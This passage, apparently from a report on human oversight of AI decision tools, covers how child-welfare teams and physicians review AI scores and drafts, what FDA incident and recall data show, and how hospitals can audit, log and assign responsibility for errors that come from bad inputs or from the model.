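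The researchers never saw a team question a score that matched its own judgment. When a score differed, the team usually looked for reasons to discount it. One worker guessed that a case would score 8, learned that the score was 15, asked about the family's history and decided to "stick with 8". Teams changed only two decisions because of a score, and both scores were high.

Some of the teams' explanations were sound, such as that the tool could not know about a child's recent injury. But some workers didn't know which records the tool used, and some expected parents' criminal histories to raise the score, although the tool did not include them. A team with these gaps in its knowledge can't tell whether an input is missing or was never part of the tool. If the Allegheny fault had occurred in Douglas County, these teams would probably have made reasonable decisions and blamed the tool's general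 weaknesses. If a false input had produced the score they expected, they would have moved on to the next case.

The teams also weighed who had made the report, which the tool could not do. They trusted health workers and police officers, and often doubted young children and adults in the middle of a divorce. These judgments were still guesses based on the reporter's role rather than a track record. A parent in a custody fight has a motive to exaggerate, but may also be the only person who has seen the abuse.

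These teams had only recently started using the tool, and they knew researchers were recording them. Teams with years of practice might treat a surprising score differently.

### Overseers who see only the AI's account

Overseers increasingly check an AI's account of a case they have not observed. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) tested this kind of oversight with a Google system that questioned patient actors by text and then drafted a medical note and a message to the patient. Experienced physicians reviewed the transcript, the note and the message. They could edit the drafts, approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation, but could not question the patient during the review.

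Each of the 60 scenarios came with ten red-flag symptoms that a good interview should cover. The AI elicited 64.2% of them, while two comparison groups of clinicians working under the same restrictions elicited 40.0% and 51.7%. The other 35.8% were missing from the AI's transcripts, so the reviewing physicians could at most notice that nobody had asked about them. Yet the physicians approved the message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of scenarios and sent only four patients for a follow-up.

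Most of the gaps may not have mattered. Independent physician evaluators who knew the correct diagnosis judged that the reviewer had lacked information in only 6.7% of cases, and the AI's first diagnosis was right in 81.7%. But the reviewing physicians' edits improved the diagnosis in at most 6.7% of scenarios and made it worse in 21.7%. The evaluators approved of the final decision in only half of the cases. When they disapproved, the most common reason was that the reviewer had not edited the note appropriately.

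A review took the physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, but they saved that time by skipping the conversation in which a doctor might have noticed something new. The actors also had no reason to lie or misremember, so the test did not cover unreliable patients.

Overseers may not check the source even when they have access to it. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. Between 13 and 15 physicians failed to address each error adequately, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one faulty reply.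 Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

Physicians were better at catching one invented procedure. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the entry, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This is a single example, but an invented procedure at least gives the reader something specific to doubt.

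Omissions leave nothing on the page for a reader to doubt, and the review *For the record* says they may be especially hard for clinicians to spot in AI-drafted notes. AI reviewers also have trouble spotting them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one error. Across eight versions of the test, the models scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission (chance is 50%).

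The model did better when asked to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged only 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes.

People can also check a specific suggestion more easily than they can search for gaps. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that lists facts an AI summary may have left out. Two clinicians each reviewed its top ten suggestions for 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 suggestions per summary, but both confirmed only 2.8, so experts often differ about what a summary should contain. All of these methods compare a note with a fuller source, so they can't find the daughter's remark about the muddled pills if nobody recorded it.

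### Whether showing the inputs helps

De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that displaying the model's inputs might have exposed the Allegheny fault. A worker who saw "earlier referrals: 0" next to a thick file would have known at once what was wrong. But they warned that workers might have trusted the display and stopped opening the files. The county's tool never displayed its inputs, so the data can't show which effect would have been larger.

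Whether overseers notice bad inputs probably depends on whether they have anything to compare them with. The zero is useful to a worker who has the file, but "breathing rate: 18" looks normal to a doctor who hasn't seen the patient. The physicians who reviewed Google's system had a transcript of everything the patient had told it, but still rarely improved the diagnosis.

A display can be more useful if it also shows where each input came from. "18, estimated by eye" or "18, no counting time recorded" would give the doctor a reason to check again. The display should show only the few inputs that would change the decision if they were wrong, because nobody will check 460 inputs. It should also appear when the overseer agrees with the system, since the Douglas County teams never questioned a score that matched their own view.

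Fogliato and colleagues describe mixed evidence for asking overseers to give their own judgement before they see the recommendation, though the practice seems sensible. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that few edits may mean either an accurate model or too little scrutiny, so a hospital should not treat a low number of edits as proof that the inputs are good.

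None of these studies randomly gave some overseers access to the original case and withheld it from others. A hospital could run such a test by having actors play patients and planting errors in the model's inputs. Some doctors would see the inputs, some could examine the patient, some could do both and some neither. The hospital should record whether each doctor made the right decision and, separately, whether they found the planted error.

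## Finding the cause after an error

An overseer can correct a decision without learning what went wrong, as the Allegheny call workers did when they overrode scores that were too low. To prevent similar errors, somebody has to work out whether the report, the model or both caused the mistake. Regulators already collect records of failures, but these contain little about the people who supply an AI system's inputs.

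### What counts as a data problem

In the United States, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must file a report with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of 266 such reports about machine-learning devices, filed between 2015 and October 2021. The analysis attributed 82% of the events to data input and 11% to the device's own algorithms and software. The 82% figure is weaker evidence against the people who collect inputs than it seems, because of what "data input" covers.

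| What went wrong | Events | Share of 266 |
|---|---|---|
| The device captured no data | 203 | 76% |
| The device captured faulty data | 15 | 6% |
| The algorithm or software failed | 28 | 11% |
| A user entered or set something wrongly | 11 | 4% |
| A user relied on the device for something it was not meant for, or departed from its advice | 7 | 3% |

The first two rows make up the 82%. In most of the 203 events, a machine broke down. Scanner arms moved by themselves, compression plates came loose, or scans stopped halfway. One mammography device accounted for 184 of the 266 events. If all 184 were failures to capture data, as most seem to have been, such failures made up 41% of the events for the other 24 devices (34 of 82).

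Only the 11 events in the fourth row resemble a reporter's mistake. In one, somebody planning radiotherapy at home on a small laptop moved the target area with an accidental click, and the colleague who approved the plan didn't notice. The devices worked from images and from signals such as heart tracings, so people had little opportunity to leave out a daughter's remark or describe pneumonia as a cold. We can therefore learn almost nothing about human reporters from the 82%.

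The last two rows contain the 18 "use problems". Ten of them involved harm to a patient (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 device problems (13%), so harm was 4.2 times as likely in use problems. This difference may partly reflect which events get reported. A manufacturer has to report a loose plate that hurt nobody if it could hurt somebody next time, whereas a user's harmless slip probably goes unnoticed.

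Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 incident reports, and some blamed the user. In five events, people having a heart attack checked themselves with a home heart monitor, which showed a normal rhythm. One of them put off seeking care. The manufacturer called these use errors because the label said that the device couldn't detect heart attacks. The rhythm may well have been normal, so a better reading or algorithm wouldn't necessarily have helped. But people took "normal rhythm" to mean "nothing is wrong with my heart", and the company could have worded that message differently.

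### Missing fields and misleading labels

Later incident reports are also hard to use. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023. None included the location of the event, so an investigator who suspects that one clinic measures badly could not use them to check. About a third had no date, and 73% lacked information on whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general.

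The labels can mislead too. Two incident reports carried the label "death", although nothing in either case suggested that the device had played a part. Another report, classed as an injury, described a heart-scan analysis that came back negative but was contradicted by a later scan. The company traced the false result to one of its analysts, not to the software. Babic and colleagues found that many events coded as algorithm malfunctions were errors by technicians or analysts. The database has no field for that distinction, so a researcher has to read the narratives one by one and rely on the company's account of the cause.

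Incident reports also describe one event at a time, which hides faults that appear only as a pattern. If a model gives a patient an 80% risk of a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can tell from that case alone whether the model malfunctioned. Similarly, a nurse who misses 40% of danger signs and one who misses 5% will both miss some, and only a comparison over many patients shows the difference.

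It isn't clear which incidents to count. The analysis of 266 events left out blood glucose meters because it found no evidence that they used machine learning, but a glucose monitoring system was one of the two products that dominated the set of 943. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 regulatory databases from around the world and found that most do not tag devices as using AI. In many places, that label depends on the manufacturer, who may have marketing reasons to claim it.

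### What recalls add

A recall at least means somebody judged a problem serious enough to act on. But studies of recalls point to different causes. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) counted 113 recalls of 40 devices and attributed 75% of them to software. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found instead that usage problems stood out. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem.

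The two results can both be right because they answer different questions. Lin and colleagues classified the stated reason for each recall. A manufacturer can recall software but not a hospital's staff or its habits, so recalls will over-represent faults in the product. Ren and colleagues looked at which kinds of complaint were associated with a recall, whatever the official reason. After adjustment for other characteristics, a usage problem was associated with a recall rate about 3.3 times as high, but the plausible range runs from 0.97 to 10.7, so there may be no link. The estimate for complaints that contained too little information to classify is similarly uncertain (3.1 times, with a range from 0.90 to 12.9).

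Some recall categories describe a symptom without identifying its cause. MedTech Dive reports on a study of 182 recalls in which the most common causes were "diagnostic or measurement errors". A wrong measurement can come from the sensor, the person holding it or the program that reads it.

### Four tests of cause

A hospital has to test for the cause of its own errors, most directly by correcting the report and running the model again. This separates input errors from model errors. The hospital must use the same version of the model and run it more than once with each report, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model under-triages the coughing man in 18 of 20 runs with the nurse's report and in 3 of 20 with a corrected one. The faulty report then accounts for most of the risk, but not all of it.

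Correcting one fault at a time also helps. The nurse's report had three faults: the invented breathing rate, the missing confusion and the comment about a cold. Perhaps correcting either the rate or the confusion would change the decision, but deleting the comment would not. An investigator who tried only the breathing rate would call it the cause and never learn that asking about confusion would also have changed the decision.

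A second test is to give an expert the original, uncorrected report. If she makes the right decision from it, the report contained enough information and the model should have made the right decision too. She must not know how the case ended, and she also needs to see reports on patients who turned out to be fine. Without those, an expert who escalates every patient will seem to have recognised every missed emergency from its report.

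The third method compares reporters. If two nurses see similar patients and the same model makes more mistakes with one nurse's reports, the difference probably comes from the reports. This comparison needs many cases. Even with 200 patients per nurse, the difference between error rates of 12% and 6% only just exceeds the margin of error of 5.6 percentage points. The comparison also can't show what caused a particular error, and the nurse with the worse results may be using abbreviations that the model misreads.

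Finally, the hospital can run reference cases, with complete reports and known answers, through the system. Errors on these can't be the reporter's fault. The hospital should enter some cases on the same form the nurses use and feed others straight to the model. If the model does well only on the cases it gets directly, something is damaging the data between the form and the model, as the failed database queries did in Allegheny.

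### An audit of 100 errors

Suppose a hospital collects 100 wrong triage decisions and applies the first two tests to all of them. Correcting the report fixes the decision in 60 of them. In 20 of those 60, an expert would have made the right decision from the original report.

| Result of the tests | Errors | What would have prevented them |
|---|---|---|
| Correction fixes it, and the expert fails with the original | 40 | A better report |
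| Correction fixes it, and the expert copes with the original | 20 | A better report or a better model |
| Correction does not fix it | 40 | A better model |

The software company can truthfully say that better reports would have prevented 60% of the errors, and the nurses can truthfully say that a better model would have prevented 60%, assuming that an expert would have got the last 40 right. The figures add up to 120% because 20 of the errors could have been prevented either way. An audit that puts each error in a single category has to count those 20 against either the reports or the model. The experiment by Bean and colleagues has the same difficulty. Bad input could explain at most about half of the loss with GPT-4o, but a better model might have asked for what people left out.

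Some of the 40 model errors may also involve bad reports. If the nurse recorded the wrong breathing rate but the model would have under-triaged the patient even with the correct one, the test counts a model error. Fixing the model alone might not have saved this patient, because the model would still have received the wrong rate.

An audit of errors also misses cases where two faults cancelled out, and a hospital that checks only its errors would assume there are none. Suppose the 100 errors came from 2,000 decisions. The hospital corrects the reports in a random 190 of the 1,900 right decisions, and the model then gets two of them wrong. That suggests about 20 such cases among all 1,900. Perfect reports would then fix 60 errors and create 20, leaving 60 errors instead of 40. Because the estimate rests on only two cases, the true number could be anything from about 2 to 70.

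It is safer to have someone who does not know the outcome write the corrected report from records made at the time. An auditor who knows that the man had sepsis will tend to include every sign of sepsis, even signs that appeared only later.

### When the case has changed

Often nobody can collect the input again. By the next day the coughing man is on antibiotics and oxygen, the author of the flagged post may have deleted it, and even a roof may have been repaired or hit by a storm.

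Other evidence sometimes survives, such as a monitor reading, an ambulance crew's notes or the daughter's memory of what she told the nurse. Her memory is the least reliable of these, because she now knows how ill her father was.

An investigator who doesn't know the true value can still run the model on all the plausible ones. If the model gives the man level 4 at every breathing rate from 12 to 40, the invented 18 did not cause the error by itself. If the decision changes at 22, the true rate matters, and the investigator knows to look for evidence of whether it reached 22. But this only tests things the form asked about, so it can't reveal a remark that nobody wrote down.

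Cases where the correct input can't be recovered should stay in the audit as "undetermined". Suppose there are 30 of these among 100 errors, and a corrected report fixes 42 of the other 70. Then between 42 and 72 of the errors came from the input. Dropping the 30 would give a figure of 60% (42 of 70), but they are not a random sample. They mostly involve things that change quickly, such as breathing and confusion, which are easy to record incorrectly.

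### Splitting the decision into steps

Rerunning a model shows that it failed, but not where. The TRACE system makes the failure easier to locate by dividing the decision into steps that people can inspect. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues built it for Noora Health, a non-profit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month from families on WhatsApp (*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, 2026). The earlier version gave a language model a list of danger signs and asked it whether each message was an emergency. Somebody had to read the model's reasoning for each mistaken answer to understand what went wrong.

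TRACE works in three steps:

1. *Translation.* A language model turns the message into English. Families write in seven languages, often mixed together.
2. *Extraction.* The model picks out symptoms from a fixed vocabulary that clinicians wrote, which maps 745 everyday phrases to 184 symptoms. It also notes context, such as the stage of pregnancy.
3. *Decision.* Ordinary software applies the clinicians' rules, 231 at first, to the symptoms, the context and the patient's stored profile. For example, reduced movement of the baby is an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first.

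On 427 test messages, 147 of them emergencies, the old system caught 56.5% of the emergencies and TRACE caught 81.0%. The improvement came from TRACE's rules. With the same rules in its prompt, the old system caught 83.7%, and chance could explain the difference from TRACE. Splitting up the decision made it easier to tell who should fix a mistake, though it did not measurably improve accuracy. In one false alarm, a mother asked a hypothetical question about swelling on her unborn baby's lungs, and the model extracted "breathing difficulty" as if she had it herself, an error that engineers have to fix. In another, a rule treated any prolonged bleeding after birth as an emergency, and clinicians could narrow that rule without changing the model.

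Some mistakes can still be explained in two ways. TRACE missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167. It correctly extracted severe hypertension, but the rule applied only to women enrolled as high-risk pregnancies, and her profile listed her under general health with no due date. Jagga and colleagues classify this as a rule that was too narrow. One could equally call it an input error, since a correct profile might have triggered the rule.

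TRACE can't show whether the message itself was true or complete. If the junior nurse had typed her note into a system like it, the software would have extracted a cough and a breathing rate of 18, found no applicable rule, and let the man wait, and a reviewer would have found no error in any step. The system also doesn't prompt for missing context, although Noora Health trains its nurses to ask for it.

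The test could not detect such errors either. Two clinicians decided the right answer for each message from the same text and patient context that TRACE received. If a family left out the one symptom that mattered, the clinicians would probably have labelled the message "not an emergency", and TRACE would have been marked correct for agreeing. The roughly 28 emergencies it missed were therefore all ones that clinicians could identify from the material. The test is a good measure of the model and the rules, but it does not measure how reliable the reporters are.

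Results from live use depend on nurses noticing mistakes. Between June 2026 and the paper's publication in September, TRACE handled 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% as emergencies. Nurses marked 17.8% of those flags as false alarms, whereas clinicians in the test judged 38% of flags to be false. Emergencies were probably rarer in live use, which should have made false alarms a larger share of the flags than in the test. The 48 rules clinicians have added since the launch may explain some of the difference, as may unusually hard test messages, but busy nurses probably also left many false alarms unmarked. Jagga and colleagues call the nurses' corrections a noisy signal and plan to check them.

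### What to log

These tests work only if the organisation kept the right records. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a language model that commented on clinicians' notes at 16 clinics in Kenya. Reviewers could compare the first note, the model's advice and the final note, so they could separate risks in the model's advice from risks in the clinician's first note. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final note. In 118 visits, the clinician's first note contained a risk that the clinician fully removed in the final one. But the reviewers had only the records, so they couldn't tell whether the first note described the patient correctly.

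Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a standard set of fields for incident reports, including the software version, the state of the input, the output, the user's response and, where possible, how many cases the system has handled. Nobody has yet tested whether these fields help. The state of the input needs to be split into several entries to separate input errors from model errors.

| What to keep | Why an investigator needs it |
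|---|---|
| The first entry and every later version, with times | To see whether somebody changed the facts after seeing the recommendation |
| Who reported, and how they knew (counted, estimated, copied, told by a relative) | To compare reporters and find weak methods |
| Original photographs, recordings and monitor readings | To correct the report after the case has changed |
| The questions on the form, and which ones allowed a blank | To see whether the tool invited the omission or the invented value |
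| The exact input that reached the model | To find faults between the record and the model |
| The model's version, instructions and settings | To run it again as it was |
| The output, what the overseer saw and what they did | To separate a bad recommendation from a bad response to a good one |
| The outcome, and the number of cases without an error | To work out rates |

Investigators need to be able to run the model version that was in use when the error happened, as well as know its version number. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates. A hospital that rents a model over the internet should get the supplier to promise to keep old versions available for investigations. Failing that, the hospital should at least run its reference cases before each change and store the answers.

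Logs like these contain private details about patients and a minute-by-minute account of how staff work. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a review, recommends that institutions decide in advance how long to keep audit records and how to investigate incidents. Institutions should also decide who may see the records, because a nurse who expects her manager to use "estimated by eye" against her will enter "counted" instead, making the most useful field in the log unreliable.

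### Responsibility when both are at fault

Sebin and Karaman Sebin divide the duties by role. Developers are responsible for the quality of the data they build on, for version control and for describing the system's limits. Hospitals are responsible for testing the system locally, organising the work around it and investigating incidents. Clinicians need information about uncertainty, the authority to override and enough time to check. This division is sensible, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the 20 errors in the audit that either side could have prevented. A regulator's approval doesn't settle this either, because *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* notes that approval leaves questions of negligence and product liability open.

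Blaming the last person who touched the data is usually a mistake. The junior nurse was wrong to enter a number she hadn't measured, but the developer had made the field compulsory, and the hospital had put someone with three months' experience at the desk, perhaps without time to measure it. Punishing her would leave the next nurse with the same form and the same queue. A manufacturer of radiotherapy planning software took a better approach in two of the 266 incident reports. It maintained that the device had worked as designed, but said it would consider changes to make the same mistake less likely.

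To prevent future errors, whoever can fix the problem most easily and reliably should do so. If a warning about uncounted breathing rates would prevent most of the 20 errors, the developer should add one, even if the nurses were careless. If the reports are so full of private abbreviations that no model could be expected to read them, the hospital should change how its staff write them.

An injured patient can't wait for an audit before being compensated and usually has no access to the logs, so it seems fairest for the hospital to pay first and then recover a share from the developer. But each side may take less care if it expects the other to pay. A developer with no liability for bad inputs has little reason to make its system check them, and a hospital that can pass on the whole bill has little reason to train its staff. Splitting the cost of errors that either could have prevented gives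 both some reason to prevent them, though no test of cause can determine whether the split should be equal.

This is different when the surveyor deliberately falsifies her data. If she copied her answers from the house next door, she isn't less responsible just because better software might have caught her. The programme may still share the blame if it paid her too little to visit every house.

The party under suspicion shouldn't run the investigation alone, no matter who pays for it. European Union law requires manufacturers to gather and assess safety data throughout a device's life, according to *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*. But the manufacturer doesn't normally hold the nurse's first entry, and the hospital may be unable to rerun the model. Each has only part of the evidence and a reason to blame the other, so an independent investigator needs access to what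 both hold.
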